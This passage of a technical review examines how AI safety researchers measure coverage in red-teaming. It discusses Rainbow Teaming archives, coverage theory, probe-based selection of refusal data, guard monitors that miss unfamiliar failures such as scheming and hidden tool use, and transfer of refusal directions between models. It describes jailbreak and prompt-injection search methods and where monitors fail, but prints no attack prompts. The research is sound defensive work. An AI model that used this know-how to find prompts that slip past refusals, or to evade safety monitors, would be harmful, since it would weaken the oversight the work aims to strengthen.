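Samvelyan and colleagues spread their search for attacks over a grid so that it would not keep returning to the same few. One axis has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and the other has ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells stores the strongest prompt found for it so far. At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. A judge compares the target model's reply to the new prompt with its reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe reply stays. After 2,000 steps against either of two Llama models of the time, about 92 percent of the stored prompts succeeded.

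An archive of this kind shows whether a cell contains a failure but not how common failures are there. A cell where one wording in a thousand causes a failure looks the same as one where every wording does. *RainbowPlus* (2025) therefore keeps, in each cell, every prompt that passes a quality threshold.

A full grid may also contain less variety than it appears to. The program files each prompt under the cell it was written for, but no classifier checks that it belongs there, and some prompts fit several cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed a filter that rejected rewrites too similar to their source, the attack success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but a measure of word overlap among the archived prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many attack methods within one framework, reports that its runs of Rainbow Teaming produced virtually identical prompts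 for different queries.

In the more recent *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had a language model score prompts from 0 to 1 on how indirect they are and how much authority they claim, then divided the resulting square into 625 cells. They call the share of cells that contain any prompt "behavioral coverage", and separately count the cells with a harm score above 0.5. Coverage in this sense measures how much of the grid the search reached, whether or not it found failures. On Llama-3-8B, the search filled 394 cells (63 percent), and 370 of them scored above 0.5. On GPT-5-Mini, it filled 72 percent of the cells, and none scored above 0.5.

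The zero for GPT-5-Mini also depends on the threshold. Its scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at 0.50, so most of its filled cells would have counted as failures at a threshold of 0.4. Empty cells are also ambiguous, because different searches of the same model can fill different shares of the grid. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues filled 36 percent of the grid and found 146 failing cells, while a rival search filled 63 percent and found 73.

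Counting categories one axis at a time hides gaps in the combinations. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which attacks AI agents, used 9 risk categories and 12 attack strategies. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy. Those attacks covered more than 95 of the 108 possible combinations when the attack came from the agent's internal state, but somewhat more than 65 when it came from the outside environment.

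Researchers chose the cells in each of these grids, and anything without an axis can go missing unnoticed. Munshi and colleagues' grid has no axis for subject, so it doesn't distinguish a failure on fraud from a failure on malware. Language is another common omission. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, points out that five standard red-teaming benchmarks are entirely in English. Deng and colleagues raise a similar objection about the kind of person a prompt is meant to come from. Developers can add axes, but five axes with ten values each make 100,000 cells.

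*AutoPI* (2026) nevertheless defends a fixed list of attack techniques, which it uses to test agents against prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). A shared list makes it possible to compare attackers, benchmarks and defenses, and it is harder to game than a diversity reward, which trained attackers tend to exploit. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) instead groups prompts by the compatibility of their texts, without a predefined grid. This avoids the researchers' categories but brings back a measure of text similarity that is the same for every target.

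### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Reinforcement-learning theory has a notion of coverage that needs neither distances nor cells. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability. Data from a distribution μ cover a policy π if there is a constant C such that

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C

for every prompt and response. Whatever the policy does then appears in the data at least 1/C times as often. If C is 10 and the policy gives some response half the time, that response makes up at least 5 percent of the data for the prompt. If the data never include the response, no finite C will do, and the data cannot show directly whether the response is a good one.

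Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a version that tolerates exceptions. For a trained model π̂, their coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

with x drawn from the prompts and y from π. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it is the share of π's responses that the model gives at most 1/N as often as π does. They prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

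Suppose π always answers an encoded harmful request with one particular refusal, and the model gives that refusal with probability 0.002. The ratio of π's probability to the model's is 500, so the refusal counts as uncovered at N = 100 and covered at N = 1,000. The chance that the refusal appears at least once is 18 percent in 100 samples from the model and 86 percent in 1,000.

The ordinary training loss is a poor guide to the coverage profile because it tracks the mean of the log ratio, while the profile describes the tail. Mean distance and coverage radius differ in a similar way. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the mean improved steadily during training, but coverage could get worse.

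For safety training, the theory suggests measuring coverage by the target's own output distribution, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the target produces. If the target refuses a request with probability 0.002, eight samples will include a refusal only 1.6 percent of the time. There is usually nothing to reward, so the developer may have to supply written refusals first. A plain request that the target already refuses half the time doesn't need them. Two requests that look equally well covered in an embedding space can therefore need different kinds of data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is less settled here than for Best-of-N.

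The same arithmetic applies to harmful replies. If safety training lowers a prompt's failure rate from 0.2 to 0.002, B is 0.99 for that prompt, but an attacker who samples a thousand replies has an 86 percent chance of getting a harmful one.

Coverage can transfer from one model to another, but the gaps can be proportionally larger among the responses of interest. In Chen and colleagues' example, a data distribution gives a correct response 10 percent of the time, and the model fails to cover a share ε of that distribution. The resulting error can reach 10ε, because the uncovered responses may all be correct ones. Suppose a proxy model replaces the data distribution and refuses an encoded request 10 percent of the time. If the target fails to cover 2 percent of the proxy's responses, those could include a fifth of the proxy's refusals.

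The coverage profile is also hard to measure because it depends on the probabilities under π, which are generally unknown unless π is a teacher model whose probabilities are available. And it takes the distribution of prompts as given. A developer could compare how often each prompt appears in attacks and in the training set, but new attacks seldom repeat a training prompt word for word, so almost every ratio would be infinite. Smoothing the probabilities with a language model would solve that problem but introduce another proxy.

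### Selecting data by the target's weak points

If failures differ between models, a developer might choose training examples where the target model is weak. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) did this for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from the model's activations at one token. In several poorly aligned models, this probability rose during the reasoning, stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The models seemed to detect that the request was harmful and then comply anyway.

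Each training example gets the score

misalignment = refusal score on the plateau − refusal score at the end of the reasoning

An example that scores 0.9 on the plateau and 0.2 at the end has a misalignment of 0.7. Yin and colleagues selected the 700 examples with the highest misalignment from a set of 40,000 and compared them with larger selections made by a keyword rule and by the safety classifier Llama Guard. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

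| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest drop in refusal score | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

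Yin and colleagues call the safety of the 700-example models comparable to that of the others. This is fair relative to no safety training, but on WildJailbreak, the small set removed 84 percent of the 7B model's failures and the full set removed 97 percent. The small set did less damage to other abilities. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 45.4 percent to 44.7 percent after training on the small set and to 42.9 percent after training on the full set.

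The baselines don't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it's unclear how much the selection rule contributed. A small random set might have done nearly as well. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, found that 500 random examples from their 80,000-example dataset came close to the full set's performance, although they used other models and a different style of response.

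The score also finds only one kind of weakness, a drop in the refusal score between the plateau and the end. If the target never recognizes an encoded request as harmful, its refusal score might be 0.1 on the plateau and 0.05 at the end. The misalignment is then only 0.05, so the method skips the example even though the target fails on it every time. A plain behavioral filter, which keeps any example that draws a harmful reply, would include it.

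The method is specific to the target model by design, because it computes scores from the activations of the model that needs repair. None of the main experiments trains one model on examples selected for another, so they don't show how much this specificity matters. Yin and colleagues note that the method may not be usable on proprietary systems because it requires internal access, and they leave proxy measures to future work.

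### Whether wider coverage carries over to new failures

Cao and colleagues' dataset, ReSA, teaches a model to summarize the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then reply or refuse. About 63,000 of its examples use prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, and about 17,000 use prompts from three other jailbreak methods. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the three other methods, then attacked both versions with methods that appear in neither training set. Including the three methods raised the share of replies that Llama Guard judged safe from 74 to 86 percent under the attack TAP and from 74 to 85 percent under ReNeLLM. In terms of B, the added examples removed a little over 40 percent of the remaining failures.

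The wider dataset was also about a quarter larger, but that probably explains little, given how well 500 examples did. Those 500 were a random sample of the whole dataset, so around 100 of them would have used the additional methods, and a small set can still be varied. A more serious concern is that the test attacks may not have been very new. Like PAIR, one of the additional training methods, TAP has a language model repeatedly revise a prompt in response to the target's replies. The gain against TAP may reflect this resemblance more than the variety of the training data.

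The training responses also mattered. Training on the WildJailbreak portion of ReSA alone gave an average of 75 percent safe replies, compared with 65 percent for 262,000 WildJailbreak examples with ordinary responses. A behavioral measure captures this difference, which a distance between prompts would miss.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, designed an experiment to separate variety from resemblance. They studied guard models, which flag unsafe conversations, rather than models that refuse. The training data excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, insecure code, hidden tool use and scheming. With its threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91 percent of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 31 percent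 across the seven excluded kinds.

They then held out one kind at a time and used the other six in two ways. In the first, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any model flagged it. In the second, they trained a single model on all six kinds together. Both approaches benefit if one of the six resembles the held-out kind, but only the single model can learn from the combination.

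The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, and about the same on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on diverse data alone. The comparison may somewhat understate the value of variety, because six models have six chances to raise a flag and probably raise more false alarms. Even so, the mixed result makes it harder to assume that covering many known failures will also cover new ones.

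### Untried prompts and moving failures

Samvelyan and colleagues' training experiment shows that B depends heavily on how the test prompts are chosen. They built 15 archives of prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. Attack success fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, which makes B about 0.997. When they ran the search again against the retrained model, 39 percent of the prompts in the new archive succeeded, which makes B about 0.58. The three held-out archives contained weaknesses found in the model before it was retrained.

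OpenAI has since built this alternation into training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model and several defender models against each other, mostly on prompt injections. The attacker's success rate fell whenever a defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A defender can then look safe because its attacker has stopped exploring. This is a reason to track the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate, as *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends.

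Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and one domain, agentic coding. The model's success rate on these held-out tests ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent. It resisted every attack in a public set of human-written injections. Because the results varied this much between tests, a single figure for the model's behavioral coverage would mean little without the name of the test.

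Using B also requires access to the target model and enough compute to retrain it. An outside team can't retrain a closed model, and nobody can test a future one. Even for the developer, comparing ten candidate datasets by B takes ten training runs, each followed by a round of testing. A small proxy model would need less compute, but it may fail on different prompts than the target model does.

Researchers can at least compute a distance for a prompt before anyone has tried it on the target. Feng and colleagues added to their guard model a measure of how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the safe training data. This raised the average share caught across the seven unfamiliar kinds from 31 to 38 percent. But the combined monitor also flagged 98 percent of harmless conversations in Swahili, a language missing from its training data, though this fell to 8 percent after the researchers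 added 20 harmless Swahili examples.

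## How far different models' representation spaces agree

Developers who can't retrain the target and attack it again have to rely on distances or neighbors in a proxy's space. Research on representational similarity shows which features of a space different models tend to share, but it does not directly estimate K and e, the constants that connect a proxy's distances to the target's in the two-model bound.

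### Neighbors and similarities

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap measures whether two models agree on which texts are close to one another. Let N_X(i) be the k texts nearest to text i in model X's space, and N_Y(i) the k nearest in model Y's. For n texts,

overlap = (1/n) Σ over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

An overlap of 1 means every text has the same k nearest neighbors in both spaces. The measure depends only on the order of the distances, not their size.

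Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the numbers themselves. For each model, one subtracts the average vector from every text's vector and takes the dot product of every pair of texts. The results fill an n × n matrix, G_X for one model and G_Y for the other. Then

CKA = Σ G_X[i,j] G_Y[i,j] / √( Σ G_X[i,j]² · Σ G_Y[i,j]² )

where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. This is the cosine between the two matrices, read as long lists of numbers. Rotating a space or multiplying all its vectors by a constant leaves CKA unchanged.

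Suppose three models each place five texts along a line:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 22 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 100 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 22 |

With k = 1, models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 1, because every text has the same nearest neighbor in both. Their CKA is 0.66, because E is much farther from the other texts in model 2. Each text's position differs by at most one unit between models 1 and 3, and their CKA is 0.996. But B, C and D each have a different nearest neighbor in model 3 than in model 1, so the overlap is 0.4. The average overlap by chance alone would be k/(n − 1), or 0.25.

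The two measures are relevant to coverage in different ways. If A to D are training examples and E is a test case, D is the nearest training example to E in both models, but the coverage radius is 6 in model 1 and 84 in model 2.

### The Platonic hypothesis and chance agreement

Much of the recent work starts from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as vision models and language models grow, they measure distances between items in increasingly similar ways. They also argued that the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. If the hypothesis held for distances between prompts, a developer's choice of proxy would matter less with each generation of models.

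In their main test, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. They compared each item's ten nearest neighbors in the two spaces and found more overlap for better language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that they saw only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same kind.

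Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate these scores in two ways. One is through width, the number of dimensions in each vector. When there are many dimensions and few texts, the vectors of different texts are nearly at right angles. Both similarity matrices then have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even if the models have nothing in common. For a fixed number of texts, CKA can approach 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity. The chance level of neighbor overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors among n items, or about 1 percent for ten neighbors among 1,024 items.

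The other comes from depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every pair and report the best match. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will be high partly by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one model, so that captions no longer match their images, and recompute the score. They apply the same shuffle to every layer and again take the best match. After several hundred shuffles, they set a threshold t that about 5 percent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

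calibrated = max( (raw − t) / (1 − t), 0 )

For example, a pair of narrow models with a raw score of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.20 has a calibrated score of 0.20, while a pair of wide models with a raw score of 0.56 and a threshold of 0.50 has a calibrated score of 0.12.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of models, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability. Unbiased CKA corrects for small samples, and Procrustes similarity measures how well one space fits the other after the best rotation.

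| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend toward greater similarity largely disappears on measures of the whole space but remains on measures of neighbors. All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would explain on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on shared neighborhoods.

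Other results limit even this narrower claim. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the neighbor test with a million items instead of 1,024 and found a much weaker trend with language ability. In a larger pool, an item's ten nearest neighbors resemble it more closely, so agreement requires finer distinctions. A safety dataset with thousands of variations on the same request is probably closer to this harder test. However, according to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the trend still continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative.

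### Which texts are near, and how near

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on the distances between close neighbors. They used a form of CKA in which similarity falls quickly with distance, as exp(−distance²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, agreement for most pairs of models was indistinguishable from chance. This setting may be too strict to be informative. Two items half a unit apart would have a similarity of about 0.000004, so the similarity matrices may contain little besides each item's similarity to itself.

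*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) improves on the earlier comparison, which changed two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the effect of scale from that of distance, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length, and calculates the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

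Like neighbor overlap, this global overlap rose with model size on the same kinds of vision and language models, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across 204 pairs. You et al. conclude that models agree on which items are related both locally and across the whole space.

However, the correlation of 0.968 is weaker evidence of agreement on the overall arrangement than it seems, because the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the vision-language pairs it studied, these links made up about 88 percent of those that two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but they showed no established trend with size.

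You and colleagues then added distances. After dividing each distance by the 90th percentile of distances in its own space, they gave each shared neighbor or link the weight

weight = exp( −|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ )

where d_X and d_Y are its distances in the two models. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. The table shows how much of the original score remained, averaged over the 204 pairs.

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10 percent | Neighbor overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
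|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The trend with model size also flattened as τ fell. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on structure much more than on geometry.

At τ = 0.01, even a mismatch of a few percent in distance removes most of a link's weight, so a drop to 5 or 6 percent does not imply almost complete disagreement about distances. A rough calculation suggests a typical mismatch of about 17 percent, or a log difference of 0.16. If the differences in log distance followed an exponential distribution with that mean, the average weights at the three settings would be 86, 38 and 6 percent, close to the observed figures. This estimate ignores the calibration and the choice of layers, so it is only an order of magnitude.

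In the two-model bound, a 17 percent mismatch between neighbors would hardly matter, since K could absorb it. It could matter more for a fixed threshold, because distances between high-dimensional vectors often fall in a narrow range, where a 17 percent change could move many test cases across the threshold. The calculation also covers only neighbors that both models share. It leaves out texts that are neighbors in one space and far apart in the other, which are the cases that make e large.

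*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers some evidence for shared geometry. For each word, it finds the vector in a model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lines up these vectors between language and vision models. Rotations preserve distances, so the two sets of vectors have roughly the same shape. But a coverage radius depends on where prompts lie, and these vectors only describe how the hidden state affects the output.

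### Pairs of language models

The neighbor and distance results from Gröger and colleagues and from You and colleagues all compare a language model with a model of images or video. A safety team would normally use one text model as a proxy for another, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports that models of the same modality agree substantially more than models of different modalities. The vision-language figures therefore probably understate how much two text models would agree.

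*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) directly measured agreement between 17 instruction-tuned language models, or 136 pairs, on questions from nine domains that include mathematics, law and programming. The table shows average agreement at three depths. The last column is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of all pairwise distances.

| Depth in the network | Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | Linear CKA | Distance ranking |
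|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One half | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Final layer | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Chance explains little of the agreement between models, since CKA was at most 0.03 after shuffling. Models from the same family agreed somewhat more than models from different families, with an average CKA of 0.87 compared with 0.82.

Scores on different measures aren't comparable, so the table doesn't show that language models agree more about distances than about neighbors. The mixture of domains probably also raises CKA, because two models can score well by placing mathematics far from law, even if they arrange the questions within each domain differently. A text's ten nearest neighbors are mostly from its own domain, and an overlap of 0.37 means that more than six of the ten change from one model to the other. Requests for harmful help are also a narrow region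 of text, so a developer who wants to know whether a proxy suits those requests should measure agreement among them.

### Coverage by neighbors or by distance

These results suggest that coverage defined by nearest neighbors should carry over from a proxy model to a target model better than coverage defined by a distance threshold, though none of these experiments measured a training set's coverage in two models. Under a neighbor-based definition, a harmful test prompt might count as covered if at least one refusal example is among its ten nearest texts in a fixed pool. This rule can be applied to both models without converting distances, whereas a rule that requires a refusal example within a distance of 0.3 would need a conversion, because 0.3 may be close in one space and far in another.

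With an overlap of 0.37, coverage measured in the proxy can easily be wrong for the target. Suppose that each of a prompt's ten neighbors in the proxy has a 37 percent chance of also being one of its ten neighbors in the target. If only one of the ten is a refusal example, it probably won't be a neighbor in the target. If five are, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one will be. A developer could therefore require several refusal examples among the neighbors instead of one. The calculation treats the ten neighbors as independent, which is optimistic for unusual prompts, where the two models may share none of the ten.

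Neighbor ranks also leave out information that matters for safety. Even a prompt that is far from every other text has ten nearest neighbors. In the five-text example, D is E's nearest neighbor in both models, but in model 2 they are 84 apart, so there is little reason to expect training on D to help with E. The bound on the target's failure rate depends on distance, which ranks can't replace. Ranks also change with the pool, because adding harmless texts near a test prompt can push a refusal example out of the top ten even though its distance from the prompt stays the same. It seems sensible to use ranks to compare a proxy with a target and to keep a loose distance limit to catch outliers.

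### Learned maps between models

Overlap and CKA compare two spaces as they are. Another approach is to learn a map that predicts the target's vector for a text from the proxy's vector, then test whether something found in the proxy still works in the target.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a reason to expect simple maps between models' representations to work. It proves that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map, sometimes with a constant shift, connects their final-layer representations. The output layer is linear, so it can undo any such change of coordinates.

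Their theorem also shows that models with identical outputs can have different distances and nearest neighbors in their final layers. Suppose one model places three requests at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the third is nearest to the first. A second model could stretch the vertical axis by a factor of ten and divide the matching output weights by ten. Its outputs would be identical, but the third request would be 5 away from the first, and the second request would be the nearest. Even the target's own distances therefore partly depend on its coordinate system, which is one more reason not to interpret a radius without knowing how fast failures vary with distance.

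Armstrong and colleagues tested maps on 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model can serve as source or target, which gives 110 ordered pairs. For each pair they fitted a ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients. If the rows of X and Y are the source's and target's vectors for the same prompts, with the averages subtracted, the fit chooses the matrix W that minimizes

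‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They then took a refusal direction from the source model, the difference between its average vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. Adding such a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless prompts. Armstrong and colleagues mapped the source's direction into the target, added it there, and counted refusals on 64 harmless prompts. They compared the result with the effect of the target's own direction:

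recovery = (refusals with mapped direction − refusals with none) / (refusals with own direction − refusals with none)

If the target's own direction raises refusals from 2 to 82 percent and the mapped direction raises them to 42 percent, the recovery is 50 percent. Mistral-7B rarely refused even harmful prompts, so the test excludes it as a target and covers the remaining 100 pairs.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Average recovery | Average coverage score |
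|---|---|---|
| 600 grade-school math problems | 2% | 0.46 |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 0.88 |
| Ordinary questions, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% | 0.97 |
| Ordinary questions, 512 prompts from other harmful and harmless datasets | 88% | 0.96 |
| Ordinary questions, 512 prompts from the same pool as the test | 102% | 0.995 |

A recovery above 100 percent means the mapped direction caused slightly more refusals than the target's own. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent, so disturbing the target doesn't produce the effect by itself. Once the map included harmful and harmless prompts, model family and size made little difference. For example, a direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101 percent in Llama-3.1-70B.

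Part of the jump from 54 to 102 percent is nearly automatic, because the map is fitted to the target's activations on the 32 added prompts, and these already show how the target separates harmful from harmless requests. A direction computed in the target from the same number of prompts, without any map, recovered 97 percent. The 54 percent figure is therefore the better indication of how much we can learn about refusal from agreement on ordinary text. It is an average over targets that ranged from 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 81 percent for Gemma-2-2B.

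### The map coverage score

The last column of the table is a score that Armstrong and colleagues derive from the fitting procedure. It measures how well the map's training prompts cover the direction the map has to carry. This differs from coverage of safety data, but the reasoning is similar.

Let δ be the refusal direction in the source. The solution to the ridge regression is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

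Suppose that the target's vectors really are a linear function of the source's, y = xA + b, plus noise that averages to zero. Subtracting the averages removes b, so Y equals XA plus noise. Substituting this into the solution gives, on average,

W = SA, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

The mapped direction is then δSA, while the target's own direction is δA. The only difference is S, and the coverage score measures how much of δ remains after multiplying by S:

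c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

S multiplies the part of δ along each principal direction of X by s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation of the training prompts along that direction. This factor is close to 1 if the prompts vary a lot along that direction and 0 if they don't vary at all.

For example, let λ = 1 and let δ have a part of 0.6 along a direction that reflects topic and 0.8 along one that reflects harmfulness. If the training prompts have s = 99 for topic and 0.25 for harmfulness, the factors are 0.99 and 0.2. The two parts shrink to 0.594 and 0.16, and c is about 0.62. Adding a few harmful prompts might raise s for harmfulness to 19, which would raise its factor to 0.95 and c to about 0.96.

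The score also limits the angle θ between the mapped direction and the target's own. For any s, s² + λ² is at most (s + λ)², so the squared lengths of the part that S keeps and the part that it removes add up to at most ‖δ‖². The removed part is therefore no longer than ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). The matrix A can stretch it by at most ‖A‖, which gives

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖ ‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

The factor κ is at least 1, and it is large when A shrinks δ much more than it shrinks other directions. With κ = 1, a score of 0.88 allows an angle of up to 28 degrees, and a score of 0.995 allows about 6 degrees. With κ = 3, the bound at 0.88 is greater than 1, so it gives no guarantee.

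In the experiments, the score c predicted recovery fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across 3,500 runs. Runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent of the refusal effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 percent. These cutoffs don't apply to every task. For a direction that picks out truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark, an average score of only 0.64 went with a recovery of 77 percent.

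The score c is less useful for choosing a proxy. When Armstrong and colleagues held the training prompts fixed and compared pairs of models, c had almost no correlation with refusal recovery (−0.05). It depends almost entirely on the source's vectors, so it can't show when a target corresponds poorly to the source. To detect poor correspondence, they replaced the target's activations with the map's predictions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, choosing the source with the smallest change raised average recovery from 54 to 67 percent. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have raised it to 80 percent.

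### Agreement that stops at the edge of the data

Armstrong and colleagues also carried over a direction that picks out correct answers to science questions from a benchmark called ARC. Recovery was only 16 percent, even though the map's training data included 600 ARC questions. The direction works on a question followed by a proposed answer, and the training data contained questions alone. Adding questions with proposed answers raised recovery to 88 percent. The original data had covered the subject but not the form of the text. A plain refusal example leaves the same gap when a jailbreak encodes a request on the same topic.

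Maps also failed on new subjects. On average, a map fitted on one of the nine domains predicted about half the variation in the target's vectors for new prompts from that domain, with an R² of 0.48. Its average R² on the other eight domains was −1.94, much worse than guessing the domain's average vector every time. Even maps fitted on eight domains did worse than that guess on the ninth, with an R² of −0.62. A new style of attack is like that ninth domain, so agreement between a proxy and a target on every known kind of prompt gives little assurance about a kind that neither the map nor the comparison included.

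A developer could adapt the coverage score to look for such gaps. δ could be the difference between the proxy's average vectors for encoded and plain versions of the same requests, instead of a refusal direction. A low score would mean that the developer can't tell from the prompts used to compare the two models whether both models treat encoding alike. The developer would need a few encoded examples to compute the score, but no harmful replies. Nobody seems to have tried this on safety data, and it can't help with attacks nobody has thought of.

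Lee and Kondor trained detectors for concepts such as toxicity on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and used a map to transfer them to other models without labeled data from those models. They compared a map of the whole hidden state with one restricted to the directions that their set of detectors uses. In one experiment, they left three concepts out of the set, including privacy violations. The table shows how well detectors for privacy violations and toxicity worked after transfer to Mistral-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

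| Concept | Whole-state map | Restricted map |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, in the set | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Privacy violations, left out | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Lee and Kondor say that whole-state alignment can hide a coverage failure, because the left-out concept transfers with no sign that it was missing from the set. But by coverage they mean the span of the detectors, and the detector for privacy violations did work under the whole-state map. The problem is therefore more the lack of a warning than a failure to transfer. This result doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose score concerns the prompts used to fit the map.

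Another of their results is more troubling for safety. With a larger set of detectors, the sentiment detector scored 0.98 on Qwen-7B and 0.97 after transfer to Mistral, and the toxicity detector fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. The jailbreak detector fell from 0.97 to 0.67 on Mistral, though it still scored 0.93 on a larger Qwen model. An average over concepts would make Qwen-7B and Mistral look well matched, even though they agree least on jailbreaks, the concept that matters most here.

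Some transfers of directions between model families have failed a stricter test, a comparison with random directions. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained four small models from different families on insecure code. The models then often put code into answers to unrelated questions. Within each model, subtracting a single direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length did almost nothing. Syed then used ridge regression to map each model's direction into the other three. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the unwanted code substantially, but in all six, random or perpendicular directions of the same length worked about as well.

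The coverage argument could explain why the mapped directions weren't specific. Syed fitted the maps on 115 prompts, which can span at most 115 directions in spaces with more than a thousand dimensions, so the relevant direction may have been largely missing. This doesn't explain why random directions had such large effects. Syed suggests that the target models are sensitive to disturbance in general. The mapped vectors may also have been longer than the models' own, since random vectors matched to the models' own directions had little effect. Without the random controls, the six transfers would have looked like evidence that the four families represent the problem in the same way.

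## Whether similar models fail on the same prompts

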